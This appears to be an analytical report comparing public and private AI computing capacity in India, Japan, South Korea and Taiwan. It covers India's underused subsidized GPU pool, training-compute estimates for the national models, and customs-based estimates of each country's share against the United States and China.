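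The most likely explanation is that the government left out the large AI models. Its reply to parliament listed 20 model proposals separately from the 237 computing projects. Without the models, each project would average about 39,000 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs running for almost seven months, which is plausible for a research group or a startup. The government has also reported giving roughly ₹1,000 crore in support to one developer, BharatGen, which could explain much of the subsidy total.

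The records don't allow a precise correction, but the Indian government had probably sanctioned at least 40 million GPU-hours by May 2026, and possibly more than 200 million. Much of this had been promised but not yet delivered. By February 9, 2026, IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore in cash for all its activities, according to veda.ng, a website that compares the mission's announcements with parliamentary records. Some sanctioned hours may also have gone unused, because projects can start late or stop early.

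### From 33,099 GPUs to 7,418

A letter from IndiaAI to the GPU providers gives a better picture of actual use. The Economic Times reported its contents, which veda.ng summarizes:

| Stage | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used | 7,418 | 22% |

The letter probably dates from early 2026. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 4, 2026) also put the share in use at a fifth.

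Takshashila's count of 15,114 GPUs in use in February is hard to reconcile with this, but it may be a count of GPUs assigned. The portal publishes a total of GPUs allocated, and the institute's figure of just over 300 users is close to the 305 beneficiaries that the government reported to parliament that month. The portal's total was 22,754 in November. Some of the drop since then may be due to projects ending, since Sarvam's six months would have run out around the turn of the year. The best estimate of GPUs in use through the portal in early 2026 is therefore about 7,400.

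There is little more recent evidence. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group that nearly 80% of the mission's GPUs were unused. Rhodium may have been repeating the figure in the letter, since the two are so close. The article also reports that companies had onboarded more than 45,000 GPUs by June, although officials still put the total at just over 38,000 in August. If the larger number is right, use would need to have grown by more than a third since the letter for the share in use to stay at 22%.

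About 25,700 of the committed GPUs had no user through the portal. Rented at the average tender price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, they would have earned about ₹7 crore (roughly $800,000) a day. The providers actually lost less than this, because they had not installed all of the GPUs and could rent some to their own customers, but the loss still explains why they wanted permission to sell abroad.

A GPU can also count as "in use" while doing very little work. According to Nvidia, Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs, and its GPUs were often idle while CPUs prepared the training data. Nvidia was advertising its own products as the solution, so it had a reason to emphasize these problems. But such problems are common, and a count of rented GPUs would not show them.

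### Slow paperwork or weak demand

Telecom Live gives three reasons for the low use: providers are slow to install GPUs, officials are slow to allocate them, and users are short of money. Rhodium puts more weight on a lack of demand. India's large IT companies prefer global clouds because they serve clients in many countries, and they mostly deploy AI services instead of building models. Few startups train models. Most AI products that Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. Indian AI startups raised only $1.3 billion last year, 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding.

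Slow approval can't explain all of the unused capacity. According to the letter, 41% of the 12,638 GPUs assigned to users were not in use, and these users already had approval. They may have lacked the money for their share of the bill, asked for more than they needed, or been waiting for the provider to set up the machines. Slow approval could still explain the larger gap between committed and assigned GPUs, but so could the other explanation.

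Officials have since blamed weak demand. Faster approval would probably help small users, but it seems unlikely to fill 20,000 GPUs. In November 2025 the portal had 194 users and 22,754 allocated GPUs, an average of 117 each. Most research groups and startups need far fewer, so a handful of large projects must have held most of the GPUs. Use of the pool depends on whether another user as large as Sarvam needs GPUs when Sarvam finishes.

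### Use in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Comparable figures for the other three countries are hard to find, and the available evidence measures different things.

Japan's old ABCI machine could not meet demand by 2024, but the current one has about seven times its 16-bit speed, so the earlier shortage is weak evidence of how heavily the new machine is used. The current machine's 6,128 H200s could supply 54 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously. At Sakura, one of the subsidized cloud providers, demand has varied enough that the company stopped buying GPUs and then started again.

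South Korea's 10,456 state GPUs from the 2025 purchase could supply about 92 million GPU-hours a year. The government says they are in use, which seems to mean assigned to users. It has accepted some applications on a rolling basis since April 2026, so some capacity was probably still unassigned, although NHN was also adding GPUs at the time. A Korean version of India's letter, with separate figures for assigned and running GPUs, would be particularly useful because users pay little or nothing.

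In Taiwan, more than 90% of Foxconn's cluster was leased on its first day, but customers pay for leased GPUs whether or not they use them. Nano 4 has been open to everyone only since June 2026, and its first month was free, so early demand would be a poor guide to normal demand. Taipei-1 comes closest to guaranteeing that someone uses its free GPUs, because it lends all 128 free H100s to one team at a time.

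India may well have the lowest use of the four, but it is also the only one with such detailed figures, so its poor reputation may partly result from better reporting.

### What 4,096 H100s can train

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes. If the hardware is known, a simple estimate is:

training operations = GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

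Utilization here means the share of peak speed that the job actually reaches. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, a large model it trained on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run cluster. For Sarvam's allotment, using the H100's dense 16-bit speed:

1. 4,096 GPUs × 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 4.05 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
2. Six months ≈ 15.8 million seconds
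3. 4.05 × 10¹⁸ × 15.8 million ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed
4. 6.4 × 10²⁵ × 40% ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. India's largest known allotment could therefore supply at most about a twentieth of the computation used to train an American model that is more than a year old. At 20% utilization, which might be more realistic given Sarvam's early problems, the share would be about a fortieth.

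This is an upper limit, and the models Sarvam released needed much less. Its larger model has 105 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion of them for each token, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, adds about 2.3 × 10²³.

The two final runs together would have taken the full cluster about a week at 40% utilization, or two weeks at 20%. Sarvam had the GPUs for six months. Developers need far more computation than the final run takes, for experiments, failed attempts, data preparation and further training after the main run. Sarvam could also have used some of the time to serve its models. Even so, the difference is large enough that IndiaAI should ask how many of the 17.9 million GPU-hours the company used. The state has a financial interest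 in the answer because, according to veda.ng, it gave the subsidy as debt that it may convert into a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam.

### The national models

The table compares models from state programs in the four countries. The developers reported the sizes and token counts, and the last column is calculated with the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations |
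|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | 105 billion | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| EKA-1 | Soket AI, India | 26 billion | 26 billion at most | 7.5 trillion | up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research, South Korea | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open | Upstage, South Korea | 102 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
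| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks, Japan | 100 billion | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | 172 billion | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 TAIDE | TAIDE project, Taiwan | 8 billion | 8 billion | 43 billion | 0.002 × 10²⁴ |

Apart from the Taiwanese model, the models all took within about a factor of three of the same amount of computation to train, although their parameter counts vary twentyfold. SK Telecom's model has five times as many parameters as Sarvam's or Upstage's, but took only about 1.4 times as much computation as Upstage's. Even the largest run took less than half a percent of the computation used for Grok 4.

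India has the widest range of projects. IndiaAI received more than 500 proposals and had selected 12 developers by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. By August it had approved 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and 8 for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, unlike those in Japan's Noetra project. Gnani.AI has released a model that turns speech directly into speech, and Avataar AI has one that generates video.

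BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, released a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages in February 2026 and eventually wants to build one with a trillion parameters. If it trains a model that large, it could become the pool's next big user. The startup ZenteiQ trained its two Dhīr models, with 2 and 5 billion parameters, on Google's AI processors rather than Nvidia's, according to Financial Express.

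South Korea runs its program as a contest. The government chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Naver's model contained a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, which counted against it because the government wanted models that Koreans had trained from scratch. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the next round with the models in the table, and Motif joined them later.

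Each team had 735 GPUs in July 2026. If these were B200s, six months at 40% utilization would provide about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, five times what SK Telecom's first model took. The teams could therefore train much larger models in the later rounds, even without the 10,000 GPUs that the science minister wanted each team to have.

Japan's GENIAC program supports many developers, usually for about half a year at a time. Its first round, in 2024, supported PLaMo-100B and the early part of LLM-jp-3's training. Both models use all their parameters for every token, an older design that takes more computation. A Japanese developer could now use about the same amount of computation to train a model like Upstage's on ten times as much text.

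Taiwan's approach required the least computation. TAIDE, a project of the National Science and Technology Council, continued training Meta's Llama 3 on text in traditional Chinese characters. The team reported about 2,300 H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter version, a request that India's portal would approve automatically. A later version builds on Google's Gemma 3. TAIDE depends on American companies for most of what its models can do, but Taiwan got a usable model with roughly a seven-hundredth of the computation LG needed. This may be enough if the purpose is to let public offices run a model in the local language on their own machines.

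It is less clear how widely people use the national models. In Segye Ilbo, Lee Kyung-sun of the Korea Information Society Development Institute says that Korean models serve mainly companies' internal needs, Korean-language services, public bodies and finance. This role is modest but fits the purpose of sovereign AI fairly well, though a government that wants users worldwide will need to judge its models differently.

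### Adapting and running existing models

Most users don't want to build a model. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Singh that his firm uses GPUs mainly to run models and to fine-tune them (train an existing model a little further for a particular task). Building a model from scratch takes more computing power and good data than most startups have.

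Fine-tuning takes very little computing power by comparison. Suppose a startup wants to adapt an 8-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of medical records. This takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a server with eight H100s can do in a little over four hours. At the portal's subsidized price of ₹92 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about ₹3,100, or roughly $35. Repeating it fifty times to find the best settings would still take less than 2,000 GPU-hours.

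Keeping a single eight-GPU server on all the time to run the finished model uses 70,000 GPU-hours a year, 14 times what the portal approves automatically. Much of that time will be idle, since few people use a chatbot overnight. The operator also needs to know that the server will be available next year at a similar price. The consultant Abhijeet Kate says that companies often promise their customers fixed prices for long periods and can't easily absorb a sudden rise in computing costs.

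A program that tries to maximize GPU-hours will look for a few developers of large models, because training takes about 80% of GPU-hours by Kate's estimate. If it counts projects instead, it can do well with hundreds of small fine-tuning jobs that barely use the hardware. India could double its 237 projects with such jobs, and the number of idle GPUs would hardly change.

Full utilization would not be a good target either, because researchers sometimes need GPUs at short notice and services need spare capacity for busy hours. A pool that is 70 or 80% full may serve its users better than one that is always full and has a long queue. But India's 22% is far lower than the need for spare capacity can justify.

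More useful measures would be how long an approved user waits for a GPU, how many of the assigned GPUs are running, and how many people use the resulting models and services. India publishes a little about the last of these. By August 2026, public bodies had put 20 AI applications from the mission's competitions into service, but the announcement did not give the number of users.

The subsidies also favor training over use, because inference falls in the 40% bracket and does not get the full refund reported for foundation models, according to Outlook Business. India paid for Sarvam to train for months on 4,096 GPUs. In February 2026, when most of the pool had no users, Sarvam introduced the resulting chatbot, Indus, with a waiting list. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar blamed limited computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *This Indian company is set to build a $2 billion AI hub*.

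## How the four countries compare with the United States and China

The United States received 72% of the world's new AI computing power from 2022 to mid-2026, and China received about 10%, according to the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database that Epoch AI opened in October 2026 and updated in November. The American share was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

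India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share the other 18% with Europe, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and the rest of the world. The publicly recorded machines in service in the four countries add up to about 92,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.3% of the world total. The true figure is higher, perhaps several times higher, because many owners publish nothing.

### How customs records become national shares

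Epoch AI follows chips through customs records as they leave Taiwan's packaging plants, and uses production data to add the chips China makes for itself. The basic arithmetic for any country is:

chips kept = imports − re-exports + domestic production that stays in the country

Customs officers record the value of a shipment but not its computing power, which has to be estimated from an assumed price. If a country imports $1.2 billion of AI servers and re-exports $200 million, it keeps $1 billion worth. At $40,000 per H100-equivalent, about the price South Korea paid in its second state purchase, that would be 25,000 H100-equivalents. If the true price were $50,000, it would be only 20,000.

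Chips that pass through a country without a proper record are a bigger problem. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the missing $3.2 billion would be 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than South Korea's two state purchases combined. A count based on Malaysia's records would count those servers as still in Malaysia. The method works least well for chips used in Taiwan, because they may never cross a border.

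The explorer also shows that a country's share can depend heavily on the unit used. China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 商傳媒, but only about 10% of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

### How many H100-equivalents there are

Converting shares into quantities requires a world total, and published totals differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. ChinaTalk later cited an Epoch AI total of 20 million. In August, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, also gave 20 million, but that figure counts chips, many of which are faster than an H100.

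*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centers, in operation or under construction, have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. Those figures imply a worldwide total of about 44 million H100-equivalents (12 million divided by 0.27), the highest of the estimates. That total would be too high if the 12 million includes unfinished buildings and the 27% excludes them.

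A lower figure fits the other evidence better. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). ChinaTalk's figure of 20 million probably covers sales to the end of 2025. Another half year of growth at the same rate would bring the total to about 32 million in mid-2026. The table applies the American shares to this estimate, assuming that the stock also grew 2.6-fold during 2025.

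| Period | World additions, million H100-equivalents | US share | US additions, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 7.7 | about 62% | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 12.3 | 72% | 8.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 12.2 | 78% | 9.5 |
| Total | 32.2 | 72% | 23.2 |

The overall American share comes out at 72%, as in the explorer. If the world total had grown from the same 20 million to 44 million by mid-2026, the share would have been closer to 74%. The match with the explorer is weak evidence for the lower total, since Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The calculations below use a world total of 32 million, which puts the American stock at 23 million. With 44 million, the American stock would be about 32 million.

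### China's stock

ChinaTalk estimates China's AI compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One author added up the chips China had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and another reached nearly the same number by working back from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models.

The 2.8 million includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts these at two-fifths of China's supply, while another ChinaTalk analysis from the same month puts them at about a fifth. On these estimates, the chips in China would equal 1.7 to 2.2 million H100s.

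Epoch AI's estimates imply a similar figure of about 2 million H100-equivalents in China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these would make up roughly a third of China's total. The smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, so an estimate of 2 million by location is compatible with one of 2.8 million by use.

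China may have added a lot since then. The US Commerce Department approved exports of more than 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Full delivery would have increased the stock in China by more than 40%, but nobody has published the number delivered, and Nvidia says it later stopped its H200 shipments. China probably has somewhat less than 3.2 million, a tenth of the mid-2026 world total, because the American share has risen in 2026 and other countries' shares have fallen.

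China's own chips will not change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Does India have 1.6%?

Epoch AI's summary of the explorer gives shares for only the United States and China. ABP Live puts India's share of the world's computing power at 1.6%, in the same paragraph as the 72% figure for the United States. It credits Epoch AI for the 78% figure in the first half of 2026 but gives no source for India's 1.6%.

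If India did have 1.6% of the 32 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 510,000. That is hard to reconcile with the power capacity of its data centers. With current servers, that much compute would need about 590 megawatts if the chips were B200s, or 870 megawatts if they were H100s. All of India's data centers had an operating capacity of nearly 1.8 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. AI chips would have to use between a third and a half of that capacity, and most of these data centers were designed for ordinary servers.

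ABP Live's 1.6% figure may come from a list that includes planned sites. One such ranking gives India 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the total for its top ten countries. Alternatively, ABP Live may have taken the figure from Epoch AI's explorer, and many of the chips may still have been in storage or have left India again without appearing in the records.

An Indian share of 0.3% to 1%, or 100,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, seems more likely than 1.6%. The upper end would still be six times India's known chips. The 1.6% figure isn't a sound basis for ranking India against other countries until its source is clear.

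### What the programs add up to

The table adds up the public programs and the main company plans, in H100-equivalents. "Delivered" here means delivered but not yet in service.

| Program or owner | In service | Delivered | Pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: subsidized pool | 25,000 | | 36,000 |
| India: Reliance, own site at Jamnagar | | 25,000 | 42,000 |
| India: Yotta's planned order | | | 545,000 |
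| South Korea: two state purchases | 26,000 | 14,000 | 22,000 |
| South Korea: National AI Computing Center | | | 34,000 |
| South Korea: Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | not published | not published | 277,000–477,000 |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,000 | | |
| Japan: subsidized cloud companies | 24,000 | | 36,000 |
| Japan: Noetra | | | 242,000 |
| Taiwan: state machines | 2,500 | | 2,000 |
| Taiwan: Foxconn | 4,000 | | 19,000 |
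| Taiwan: other known machines | 4,000 | | |
| Total | 92,000 | 39,000 | 1.26–1.46 million |

Several entries depend on assumptions. India has not published the full chip mix of its GPU pool, so each GPU already in the pool counts as one H100, and the 10,000 GPUs in the new round count as B300s. Yotta's order counts as 50,000 Rubins and 45,000 Blackwells. The order may overlap with the new round, in which Yotta was bidding. The Korean center's 15,000 chips count as B200s, and the figure for Foxconn's cluster is estimated from its electricity supply.

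The pledges are about 15 times as large as the machines in service, and at least two-thirds of the pledges come from Yotta and the four Korean companies. These pledges are among the least certain, because Yotta had not placed its order as of late August 2026 and the Korean companies have not published how much they have installed.

The next table sets the total in service beside American and Chinese holdings.

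| Holder | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the four countries' known total |
|---|---|---|
| Four countries, known machines in service | 92,000 | 1 |
| Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 77,000 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | 12 |
| China, chips in the country, end of 2025 | 2 million | 22 |
| China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 30 |
| United States, mid-2026 | 23 million | 250 |

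Epoch AI describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. Dünya's *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor* reported in August 2026 that the largest known site had reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The article didn't name the site, but it was very probably Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which works out to about 77,000 H100-equivalents.

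The American figure includes chips that are not yet running, so the fairest comparison also counts the four countries' known delivered chips, which total 131,000. The United States has about 180 times as much computing power as those chips. A single American site has more than eight times as much as those chips, and a single Huawei site has more than half as much.

### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs, step by step

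South Korea's agreement with Nvidia is the best-known pledge in the four countries, and it looks very different at each stage of the conversion.

1. The pledge is worth about 590,000 H100-equivalents (260,000 × 2.27) if every GPU is a B200, or about 390,000 if SK and Naver buy only the slower RTX PRO 6000.
2. The government had received its first 13,136 GPUs by November 2026, and probably about 6,000 of the B300s in its second purchase. Together these equal about 40,000 H100s, or 7 to 10% of the pledge.
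3. Only the first purchase was in service, with 26,000 H100-equivalents. That is 4 to 7% of the pledge.

South Korea's full pledge of 590,000 H100-equivalents is 1.8% of the world's stock in mid-2026 and 2.6% of the American stock. The United States added about 9.5 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, or some 52,000 a day. At that rate, it took 11 days to add as much as South Korea's pledge provides over about five years, and less than five days to add as much as Japan plans to install for Noetra.

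The comparison is a little unfair to South Korea, because the country's plans have grown since the agreement. SK alone now wants to build many times as much as the agreement covers. But the newer plans are mostly letters of intent, while at least some of the capacity in the original agreement is running.

### Why the two counts differ

Customs data should give a higher figure than the table, mainly because the table leaves out foreign-owned data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Assuming the same share of the mid-2026 stock, they would own almost 23 million H100-equivalents. If 1% of that were in the four countries, it would come to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the total of the table's first column.

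The large American cloud companies almost certainly have some AI chips in the four countries. Microsoft opened a large data center in Hyderabad in August 2026, and all of the companies have sites in Japan. None of them publishes its number of AI chips by country.

The table also omits undisclosed purchases by local companies. Nvidia counted 65,000 GPUs in South Korea in October 2025, before the government's first shipment arrived, so none of those chips are in the table. If they are half as fast as an H100 on average, including them would more than double South Korea's total in service. Japanese and Taiwanese manufacturers may own thousands of GPUs too, since companies that use chips for their own research have little reason to announce them.

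Transshipment makes customs figures too high in some places and too low in others. ChinaTalk quotes Chris McGuire, a former US security official, as saying that four Southeast Asian countries import far more AI chips than their economies would suggest. By that measure, Singapore ranked third in the world, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. Chinese customers rent some of those chips where they are, while others move on to China. A similar flow through India or Taiwan could inflate that country's figure, although there is no evidence of one on the scale seen in Malaysia.

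Adding pledges to the table's totals raises the four countries' combined compute to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, equal to almost 5% of the world's mid-2026 stock. Customs records don't include the pledged chips because they have not been shipped, and many have not been made. When a bottom-up total exceeds the customs figure, the first thing to check is whether it includes pledges.

### Rankings that put South Korea ahead of China

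Some popular rankings do include them. One published on the chart site Voronoi gives these figures. The last column is the computing power divided by the number of chips.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 million | 5.7 million | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 million | 188,000 | 122 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 million | 54,000 | 130 |
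| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | 255 |
| India | 1.2 million | almost 500,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 628,000 | 0.6 |

No chip has the computing power of 255 H100s, and the Rubin, the fastest Nvidia chip in production, is equivalent to only 8.8. The ranking probably includes the full capacity of planned sites in its computing power totals, but omits those sites from its chip counts when the developer hasn't said how many chips it will buy. South Korea's total of 5.1 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.2 gigawatts even with Rubins, so one or two very large proposals could account for nearly all of it. The state's GPUs in service provide about 0.5% of the 5.1 million.

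The figures can also be checked against the world total. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* gives almost the same American figure, which it credits to Epoch AI's data on clusters, and a total of 79 million H100-equivalents for ten countries. That total is well above even the highest estimate for all the AI chips in the world in mid-2026.

China's position is also wrong, because its developers reveal little about their clusters. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese numbers in this data as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because there is too little information. A ranking that combines ambitious plans from Seoul and Abu Dhabi with a partial list from China will place South Korea far ahead of China, even though China has about 50 times as much computing power as South Korea's known machines.

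Cluster data are more useful when they cover only existing machines. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites an Epoch AI analysis that put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at 14 to 15%, fairly close to the shares based on customs data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used the same kind of data and concluded that Japan, long a leader in scientific supercomputing, had only a marginal role in AI.

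India ranks third in the world on Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, with 21.6 points to 78.6 for the United States and 37.0 for China, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs*. India owes this position to its engineers, startups, research and government programs. The American score is less than four times India's, but if India has 1% of the world's computing power or less, the American stock of chips is at least 70 times as large as India's.

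### Are the four countries catching up?

A country catches up only if its stock of AI computing power grows faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, the world's stock will grow at about the same rate. The stock used to grow faster, and Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts its average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

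If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that wants to keep its share needs about 6 times its late 2026 stock by the end of 2028, 16 times by the end of 2029 and 39 times by the end of 2030. The next table assumes that every pledge in the earlier table results in working machines. The last column shows when the world's stock will have grown by the same multiple as the country's. A country gains share only if it receives everything before that date.

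| Country | Delivered or in service, late 2026 | With all pledges | Multiple | World reaches the same multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50,000 | 673,000 | 13 | late 2029 |
| Japan | 30,000 | 308,000 | 10 | mid-2029 |
| South Korea | 40,000 | 373,000–573,000 | 9–14 | mid to late 2029 |
| Taiwan | 10,500 | 32,000 | 3 | early 2028 |

Japan has the best chance of temporarily increasing its share of the world's AI compute. Noetra's data center should open in June 2028, about a year before the date in the table. But the gain would be small and would not last without further purchases. The center's 242,000 H100-equivalents equal 0.75% of the world's stock in mid-2026, but would be 0.12% of the 200 million that could exist by mid-2028.

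South Korea is likely to miss its date if it relies on the Nvidia agreement alone, which runs to 2030. Hyundai's site is not due to be fully running until early 2030. India's result depends almost entirely on Yotta. Without Yotta's order, India's known stock would grow only 2.6-fold, about as much as the world's stock grows in a single year. The order would have been very difficult under the American export rule of January 2025. A KPMG partner told Business Today that the rule would in practice have capped India at about 50,000 GPUs.

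The multiples also look impressive because the known starting stocks are so small. If India has 510,000 H100-equivalents, as the 1.6% would imply, the same pledges would little more than double its stock, and the world's stock doubles in nine months.

Private data centers could let South Korea catch up to some extent if SK and its partners find the tenants and the electricity. The country plans 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2029, which would hold about 13 million H100-equivalents if the owners filled them with Rubin GPUs. That would be at least four times what China has now and about 1.7% of a projected world stock of 790 million at the end of 2029. South Korea would need to build only about a tenth of this capacity to keep its present share of the world stock, counting its older GPUs. However, much of the new capacity would serve American companies.

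The world's AI compute cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year indefinitely either. A stock of 790 million H100-equivalents would need about 500 gigawatts at Rubin's efficiency, nearly five times South Korea's record electricity demand. Newer chips will need less power for the same work, but the savings probably won't be large enough to sustain that growth. If world growth slowed to about 1.8-fold a year, the four countries could keep their combined share with their existing pledges, provided that all the pledged compute arrived by the end of 2030. A slowdown might not help them if a memory shortage caused it, though, because Nvidia's largest customers would still be supplied first.

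Press forecasts can make world growth look even faster. Satariano and colleagues expect the number of chips to double every nine months, from 20 million in August 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation of chips is faster. When Google's supplier Broadcom doubled the computing power of its quarterly shipments in the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips it shipped rose by only about 65%.

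The comparison also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's newer inference index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. One GB300, the rack version of the B300, scores eight times as high as an H200, so about 770 GB300s would match the 6,128 H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide half of the world's computing power at 8 bits but 73% of its capacity to run agents. Countries whose public machines are mostly Hoppers are therefore further behind in capacity to run agents than the tables show.

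Late buyers' chips also rate higher on this measure. The index rates a Rubin at about 2.2 times a GB300 and nearly 18 times an H200, compared with 8.8 times an H200 at 8 bits. Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would count as about 480,000 H200s for running agents, twice their 8-bit figure. These figures are calculated, and a test with the model Kimi K3 on GB300s reached only about half the expected speed. Even so, a government that mainly wants to run models for its citizens loses less by buying late than one that wants to train a leading model now.
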